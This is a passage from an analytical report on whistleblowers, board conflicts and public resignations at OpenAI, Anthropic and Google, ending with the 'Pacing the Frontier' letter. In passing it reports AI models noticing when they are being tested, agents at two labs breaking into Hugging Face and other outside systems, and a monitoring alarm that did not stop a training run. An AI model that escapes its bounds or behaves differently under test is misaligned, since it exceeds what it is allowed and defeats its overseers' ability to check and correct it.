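Colleagues have to decide whether to speak up long before any court rules. The engineer from the earlier example expects to gain $150,000 by speaking, but would lose $600,000 if the company retaliated. She would put the chance of retaliation at 20% if she trusted the company and 45% if she knew that it had dismissed a critic in retaliation. After a colleague is dismissed with a vague explanation, she thinks it 41% likely that the company retaliated. Her new estimate of her own risk is 0.59 × 20% + 0.41 × 45%, or about 30%. Her expected loss is therefore about $180,000, which is more than her expected gain, so she keeps quiet.

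She stays silent although she believes the dismissal was probably justified. Even if it was, the company has silenced her, because she can't see the evidence and has a lot to lose. If the company had given a specific written reason, her suspicion would have fallen to 15%, her estimate of the risk to about 24% and her expected loss to about $142,000, and she would have spoken.

Google staff have said for years that they fear retaliation. In October 2021, more than 90 Google workers and 300 at Amazon signed a letter against Project Nimbus anonymously, "because we fear retaliation", according to Computer Weekly. Liguori told the BBC in 2026 that people at DeepMind felt watched and unable to speak, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Other current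 and former staff described similar fears to the BBC, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. These accounts don't establish that a particular dismissal caused the fear, or how many employees share it.

A dismissal can also prompt colleagues to leave. Kim alleges that most of xAI's safety team left after he did, which would mean xAI lost the people most likely to notice further problems with Grok. They may have had other reasons for leaving.

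Other colleagues respond by speaking out together, since a group is harder to punish. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter after Gebru's departure. At DeepMind, about half a year after the engineer lost his job, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted in 2026 supported seeking union recognition. The vote covered only that union's members, and Google's military contracts probably mattered more to them than his case.

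## Directors who criticised OpenAI, and who controls the board

Gebru, Kim and the other employees could only try to persuade their managers, whereas a director can vote to remove those managers. The law also requires directors to stay informed and to put the organisation's purpose ahead of their own interests. In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, so its directors' duty was to the charity's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. A chief executive can dismiss an engineer who criticises him, but he works for the board and can't dismiss a director by himself.

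A director is weaker than an engineer in other ways. She may visit the office only for meetings, and she learns most of what she knows about the company from the executives she is supposed to oversee. Her vote also achieves little if the staff refuse to accept the result. OpenAI's directors had both problems in November 2023.

### The paper that compared OpenAI with Anthropic

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board and was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. *Decoding Intentions* recommended costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer some loss if it fails to follow through.

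One of their three case studies compared AI companies. OpenAI had published a long document about the risks of GPT-4, but the co-authors thought it did little to show the company's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The co-authors took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

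The criticism was mild and revealed no secrets. It was also open to challenge, because a delay is a costly signal only if the company gives something up by waiting, and outsiders couldn't easily tell how ready Claude had been.

Altman objected in an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism quoted. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". That is a reasonable worry, because readers may assume a director is drawing on inside knowledge. Toner emailed the other directors about the paper only after Altman complained, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). Still, her duty was to the charity's mission, and a director who thinks the company is making a race more dangerous may serve that mission by saying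 so.

The Star also reported that Altman tried that month to have Toner removed from the board. He spoke to directors one at a time, and when they compared notes they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal, according to a source quoted in the New Yorker. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

The board then had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at some point supported removing Toner. If removal took a simple majority, Altman needed four votes. With his own vote, Sutskever's and probably Brockman's, he would have needed only one more. This gave him a strong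 motive to exaggerate his support, but it doesn't show that he did.

### The dismissal and the return

Directors had argued for more than a year about who should fill empty seats, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Willison in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. The seats mattered because the four directors who eventually dismissed Altman had exactly the majority they needed, and would have been one vote short if he had replaced Toner with an ally. According to the same reporting, researchers who later left to form Anthropic had gone to an earlier board to try to push Altman out, and resigned when they failed.

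Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it wasn't feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He took his concerns to Toner and the other outside directors. They asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He used a disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

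On 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. In their announcement, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them (O'Brien, 2023), but gave no example. They had kept the plan secret so that he couldn't stop it, which meant they had not prepared the executives, the staff or Microsoft, the company's largest investor, to accept the decision.

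That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter, though he didn't know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

By Monday, most employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Sutskever signed it too. On 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

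### Why the staff signed

About 95% of employees eventually signed the letter. Money is an obvious possible reason. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion. Many employees were weeks away from selling shares, and the crisis endangered the sale. This gave them a motive to sign, but it doesn't show that they signed for the money. Because almost everyone signed, it is hard to tell whether employees with more equity were more likely to sign, and nobody has published such a comparison.

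Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman. Many employees posted messages of support for him and for one another. But people with serious complaints about him also wanted him back. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she later testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Sutskever, who had worked with the staff for years, had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

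Murati's own explanation was that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Other executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that letting this happen would betray its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The staff letter complained about this remark, and Sutskever confirmed its substance under oath. The remark is a defensible reading of a charity's purpose, since a charity founded to protect humanity might have to close a dangerous laboratory. But it probably made the people who had built the company more afraid.

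Fear of collapse is the best-supported explanation, at least for the executives, but it is hard to separate from money. In a hypothetical example, an engineer's shares are worth $1,000,000 if OpenAI survives and nothing if it collapses. She thinks the chance of collapse is 60% without Altman and 10% with him, so his return is worth $500,000 to her. A colleague who owns no shares but believes that OpenAI will build AI more safely than its rivals also wants him back to prevent a collapse. Both sign, so their signatures don't show whether money motivated them.

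Some may also have signed because others would have noticed if they refused. Toner said in 2024 that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. That is her interpretation, and she had lost her board seat over the affair. Still, a signed letter is a worse measure of opinion than a secret ballot.

The directors made all of this worse by explaining so little. Employees knew what they could lose, but not what Altman was supposed to have done. This time the critics had fired someone rather than being fired themselves, so the staff were suspicious of them.

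### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report (OODA Loop, 2024).

In the summary, OpenAI attributed the crisis to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but too quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The decision to remove him, it found, did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

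These findings don't clear Altman of dishonesty. WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement accurately described the old board's reasons, so the directors did believe that he had not been candid with them. The summary includes no finding on whether they were right. The finding that his conduct didn't mandate removal also doesn't mean that removing him was wrong, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive it isn't required to dismiss.

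Summers and Taylor supervised the review after joining the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a result that allowed him to stay. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. The findings about haste look sound, because Sutskever himself later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Outsiders can learn little from the review about whether Altman lied, because the report is unpublished.

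Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement, which appeared in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024). They had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

### The former directors and their successors

Toner and McCauley made their case more fully in a May 2024 article for The Economist. They argued that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance had failed, and that governments had to regulate AI companies because self-governance could not withstand the pressure of profit. They wrote that senior leaders had told them of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

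Two days later, Toner gave examples in a podcast interview. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but that after years of this the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

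*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives an example of the safety complaint. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. If this is accurate, WilmerHale and the former directors may both be right about safety. The directors couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about it, even if they didn't think any particular product was dangerous.

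Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist at the end of May. They rejected the former directors' account and said that WilmerHale had found no safety concern that required replacing Altman. In six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming". They regretted that Toner kept returning to questions the review had examined.

Their experience is evidence, but about a different period. A chief executive who has just survived a dismissal for lack of candour, and knows that lawyers are reading his messages, has strong reason to be forthcoming. Their stronger point was that someone had now interviewed both sides, which the old board had not done. They could have strengthened it by publishing what the investigators concluded about each of Toner's examples.

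### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs xAI, sued OpenAI over its change from a charity into a business. OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena some of its outside critics. Sutskever gave a deposition in the case in 2025, and at the trial in the spring of 2026 several people repeated under oath what they had previously told only colleagues or reporters.

Toner repeated that the directors had learned about ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time of the launch, partly supported this account, saying that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release without any communication with directors. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had an interest in the case. A former director who had voted for the dismissal also testified to a "toxic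 culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

Murati gave more specific evidence, saying Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati now runs a rival company, but her account reflected badly on her too, since it raised the question of why she had wanted Altman back.

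Sutskever's memo described the same episode, but he had heard about it from Murati and had not checked it with the general counsel or anyone else involved. He admitted in his deposition that he had never really known whether Altman wanted the model to skip the review. He also relied on Murati for a claim about why Altman had left the start-up investor Y Combinator, which he didn't verify. His account of these episodes therefore doesn't independently corroborate hers. He said that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". In the memo, he suggested other people whom the directors might question, but he didn't know whether the directors had spoken to them.

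The testimony also indicates that Toner's paper did not cause the dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), she said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point and that he had been thinking about the dismissal long before she published. Altman's response to the paper more likely gave the directors another example of conduct they already distrusted.

Altman conceded little on the stand. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put the former directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times when he had not, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (KIOS, 2026).

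The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

### Who can hear a complaint now

After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline only passes complaints on, so the effect of a complaint about the chief executive depends on who receives it and whether they could remove him.

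OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business, OpenAI Group. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar role. It has the right to choose a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees hold no shares in the company.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|
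| OpenAI Foundation board | Its existing members | Replace the directors of OpenAI Group |
| OpenAI Group board | The Foundation | Dismiss the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation board | Stop the release of a model, but not dismiss an executive |
| Anthropic's board | The trust and the shareholders | Dismiss the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees, after the company chose the first ones | Replace the directors it chose, but not dismiss an executive |

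On paper, OpenAI's Foundation is very powerful. But when the new structure began, nearly all its directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, so a complaint passed from one board to the other would have reached mostly the same people. The exception was Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, who sat on the Foundation's board but was only an observer on the other. In October 2026, board members and the safety committees received the dismissed researchers' letter. The committees could act on a warning about a model, but only the board could do anything about an executive.

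An insider who distrusts everyone on these boards can also write to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. They negotiated the terms of OpenAI's conversion, including the safety committee's power to stop a release. They can investigate and sue, but they don't choose who runs the company.

Anthropic separates the two levels better, because no executive is a trustee. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela sit on the company's board, so a complaint about either would have to go to the other directors or to the trustees. To remove an executive, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and this would work only if those directors held a majority on the board. The trustees also depend on the company for much of their information, as Toner did at OpenAI.

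A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has described this as a safeguard in case the arrangement fails. But if the trust were behind a dismissal that angered investors, they could try to use the same power to weaken the trust. The trust is not publicly known to have overruled Anthropic's executives, so nobody knows whether the staff and shareholders would accept such a decision.

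## Public resignations and how the companies answered

A researcher who doubts that any board would act on her complaint can resign and publish it instead. Unlike a critic the company has dismissed, she chooses the day and the wording. Her managers then have to decide, often within hours, what to say about her. Public resignations had become so common by October 2026 that David Robinson, who was leaving OpenAI, described himself as a kind of cliché, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*.

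### Six kinds of reply

The easiest reply is silence, though it is hard to recognise, because a company that reporters say did not immediately respond may only have missed a deadline. A company can also thank the critic for her work without answering her claim, dispute her facts, or attack her motives, for example by calling her a publicity seeker. It can also say it agrees with her, or change what it does.

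In October 2024, Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. OpenAI disputed this, saying that its use of publicly available data was lawful. Its reply addressed what he had said, and courts can decide who was right. Balaji died the following month, and the San Francisco medical examiner found that he had died by suicide.

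Outsiders most easily mistake agreement in words for a change of practice, because a company may begin by saying that a critic has a point whether or not it plans to reform. If a critic says that her lab releases models before it has finished testing them, an executive can agree in words by replying that testing is vital and the lab must do better. The next release will show whether anything changed. If the lab holds the model back until the testers finish, loses a month of sales and lets an outsider confirm the dates, it has sent what CSET would call a costly signal.

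That still doesn't show that the critic caused the change. The lab might have found a dangerous fault at about the same time, or a regulator might have asked for the change. To credit her, we would want minutes or emails showing that managers discussed what she said and made the decision after she spoke, but companies rarely publish such records. It would also help if the change matched her complaint more closely than it matched the fault or the regulator's request.

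### Eight departures

The table classifies the replies to eight people who left OpenAI or Anthropic. The last column lists what happened afterwards, whether or not the critic caused it.

| Critic | Claim | Personal cost | Reply | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Gave up his team, but soon joined Anthropic | Agreement in words | OpenAI dissolved his team and created a safety committee |
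| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | No lab is ready for artificial general intelligence, and neither is the world | Gave up his post; other losses undisclosed | Thanks | OpenAI dispersed his team |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, January 2025 | The race between labs is a very risky gamble | Undisclosed | No known public reply | None known |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI, 2025 | Economic research was turning into advocacy | Undisclosed | Rebuttal | None known |
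| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising will tempt OpenAI to exploit what users confide | Undisclosed | No immediate comment | None known |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The world is in peril, and values are hard to act on | Undisclosed | Thanks, and a correction about his role | None known |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Both companies are gambling with people's lives | Unvested shares and a career in the industry | No immediate company comment; two colleagues agreed | Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slower pace |
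| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Trial and error guarantees growing failures | Gave up his post; other losses undisclosed | Rebuttal, with a list of safety improvements | Too early to tell |

Leike's case shows that a company's agreement with a critic can mean little in practice. He had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint about the company's safety culture. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. But OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, which the team reportedly never got, and the company dissolved the team instead of giving it more.

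About ten days later, OpenAI announced a new safety committee of the board. This was a real change, but the committee dealt with oversight in general rather than the shortage of computing power that Leike had described, and Altman was one of its first members. Safety researchers kept leaving. Fortune (2024) named eight who had gone by August, including the co-founder John Schulman, though some may have left for other reasons.

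Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence. He said he wanted to publish more freely, and the company wished him well. OpenAI had little to rebut, since he had said that nobody was ready, including its rivals. Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left two months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported his warning the week the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model. On the Monday Adler made his announcement, Altman called DeepSeek's arrival "invigorating". Altman was publicly welcoming the kind of competition that Adler feared, though he wasn't answering Adler.

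Cunningham, an economist, criticised OpenAI in a parting message to colleagues and did not set out to do so in public. Wired reported in December 2025 that he had described a conflict between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI said that the team's analysis was rigorous. Jason Kwon told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. Kwon's description of a company's job is fair, but it doesn't show whether managers had discouraged unwelcome findings.

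Hitzig and Sharma left in the same week. Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI, wrote in the New York Times that users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected these promises to weaken as the company came to depend on advertising revenue (Tech Brew, 2026). Her prediction is easy to check because researchers can compare the chatbot's answers about advertised and unadvertised products, and anyone can see whether the labels stay.

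Sharma led a research team on safeguards. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no example from Anthropic, so the company had no specific accusation to answer. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety. The correction was accurate and useful, since readers could easily have misunderstood his title, but it also made his warning sound less important.

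The companies are not known to have publicly attacked the motives of any of the eight who left. Courtesy may be part of the reason. Most of the eight also had friends among the remaining staff, who would have noticed if the company had insulted a respected colleague for leaving.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relayed his interview with the Wall Street Journal. Four months later, on 8 September, he resigned in a series of posts on X, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence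 and gambling with our lives".

Coxon's first-hand knowledge covered how the labs build models and how their staff talk. He said that colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the run-up to AI that can improve itself. He told Axios that models detecting when people are testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. So his charge of irresponsibility was mainly about what the race would do to a well-meaning company, rather than anything it had already done. Stanciuc (2026) similarly wrote in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but didn't call it fake.

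Coxon warned the Journal that in the more aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published the full text of his posts in Turkish. In them, he was more hopeful about cooperation, and argued that the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace. He thought that preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

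After giving up his unvested Anthropic shares, he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers people who see every warning about powerful AI as an advertisement for it. He still has a financial interest in the industry because he owns OpenAI shares, but he had just told more than 100 million people that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, which was unlikely to raise their value. He may lose more by leaving the industry altogether than he did by giving up the Anthropic shares.

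Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Two of Coxon's senior colleagues answered him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was speaking for himself.

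These were personal statements, so they don't commit the company to anything, but they are good evidence that senior people at Anthropic could speak frankly in public weeks before a planned stock market listing. Neither man is known to have suffered for it.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace at the frontier and promised to bring in outside evaluators. Altman endorsed the plan. TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that chief executives had "suddenly" begun to call for a slowdown after the resignation. The calls did follow the resignation, but Amodei had supported the idea for months. Coxon may have brought the announcement forward, but he is less likely to have determined its content. He had asked for an agreement between labs and perhaps a temporary ban, while the part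 of the plan Anthropic could carry out alone was bringing in outside evaluators.

### David Robinson

Robinson had been much closer to OpenAI's safety decisions. In three and a half years there, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. His essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October.

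OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures get larger as the systems become more capable. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company needed "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

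He supported this with two claims about matters he was in a position to know. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. He also described a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a somewhat sensational Chinese account of the essay. OpenAI could confirm or correct both claims from its staff records and logs.

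Robinson mainly predicted that the failures would continue and grow. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quoted his view that "autonomous swarms of AI agents" could act without human permission even if humans did not completely lose control. He also thought that researchers can measure only crudely how well a model shares human values. He wanted them to find a way to make models choose safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before anyone builds much stronger ones.

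He gave up an influential job and has not said publicly what else he lost. OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested equity, so he presumably kept his. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his own, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Renuncia un empleado de seguridad de OpenAI y denuncia una cultura rota* (2026). Professional help makes an essay more polished and may make some readers suspicious, but it doesn't change how long the training run continued after the alarm.

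The essay came two days after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) pointed out that TechCrunch had reported no connection between the two events. Robinson had probably planned the essay before the dismissals, since a magazine normally needs more than two days to edit and publish one.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not attack Robinson in his reply. He said that the company keeps its models within what it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also said OpenAI was making its research environments more secure, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

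This reply is better than silence, and part of it is clearly true, because OpenAI did pause training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a pause after a break-in is exactly what Robinson meant by trial and error. Earlier monitoring would answer his complaint about the alarm if it could also stop a run automatically. Pusateri's statement did not address the lack of people from aviation or nuclear power, which would be fairly cheap to fix. Hiring such people and giving them authority to delay a launch would be a change of practice closely matching what Robinson asked for.

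### "Pacing the Frontier"

The best candidate for criticism that companies absorbed is an employee statement rather than a resignation. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing this process.

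Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition, and OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quoted both endorsements and considered the statement the most important open letter in years. Two years earlier, OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise it. Now it was endorsing a public warning from hundreds of its current staff about its main line of research.

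The petition was less clearly a criticism of the companies. Its signatories asked a government for help and did not ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) observed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the company conceded little to its critics by endorsing it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the effort, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

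OpenAI had a part in the wording. It may have helped staff express what everyone already believed, or it may have removed a demand on the company in return for its support. In the second case, the company would have absorbed the protest and weakened it. Comparing the early drafts with the final text would show which happened, but nobody has published the drafts.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, thought the text far too soft. He objected to its opening claim that a better future was "not guaranteed", when some experts think AI is more likely than not to destroy civilisation. thezvi agreed that the vagueness was deliberate, but defended it because stronger wording would have lost signatures. Both are probably right, and a text soft enough for chief executives to sign commits them to very little.

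Some employees went further than the statement in the comments they added to it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Schulman, by then at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more openness about how labs train models and use them internally. Schulman's and Wolfe's requests test the companies better than the statement does, because a lab could act on them now and would have to give something up to do so.

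The share of anonymous signatures is also some evidence of how safe people felt. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signatories (about 24%) were anonymous, even though their own leaders were signing the statement. They may have signed before they knew that their employers would approve, or they may have feared abuse from strangers more than they feared their managers.

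The signatories were also a small minority of the workforce. Andrew Trask compared the names with LinkedIn's employee counts and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The overall share was about 4%, well below Jasmine Wang's guess of 8–10%. LinkedIn's figures are rough, however, and the list grew after he counted. None of the best-known signatories came from xAI.

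### What moved the companies

Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training "partly in response" to the letter. But Axios reported on 30 July, two days after the letter appeared, that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause. The letter had almost no time to cause that first pause, though it could have made later ones longer or easier to announce. Anthropic's pause also came after it discovered that its own models had broken into outside systems.

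Comparing labs is little help in determining whether the letter or the incidents led them to pause. If the letter did, labs with many signatories should have paused whether or not their models had escaped, and if the incidents did, only labs with incidents should have paused. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both the best-known incidents and the most signatures.

A rough calculation shows why credit is hard to give after an emergency. Imagine 100 labs that have each just had a serious breach. Say that 80 of them would pause training without any pressure from staff, and 90 would pause if their staff had also published a letter. If the letter never puts a lab off, then it made the difference at only 10 of the 90 labs that paused, so the chance that it mattered at any one of them is

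(90 − 80) ÷ 90 ≈ 11%

Letting outside evaluators work inside the company is a less obvious response to a breach. In a hypothetical case where 20 labs would do it without a letter from critics and 50 would do it after one, the letter made the difference at 30 of the 50, so there is a 60% chance that it mattered at any one of them. This is why critics should get more credit for a measure that the emergency did not already demand.

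Commercial interest could also explain the endorsements. A lab that slows down loses customers unless its rivals slow down too. The leading labs also have the most to lose from cheaper rivals. Willison noted that in the same summer Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. International limits on AI development could restrain the makers of such models too. But the endorsements could also hurt the companies commercially. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that their product may become uncontrollable could deter investors, even if it also makes the product sound powerful.

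Regulation may have mattered more. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had restricted new models while publishing few rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The Financial Express article *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* noted that the letter came just before the 60-day deadline in a presidential order on AI, while Altman was in Washington to meet officials. A company facing unpredictable restrictions has good reason to ask for an orderly system that also binds its competitors.

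On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause development, so its endorsement was not a change of mind. OpenAI's may have been more of a change, since Axios described Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration and said the breach had rattled him.

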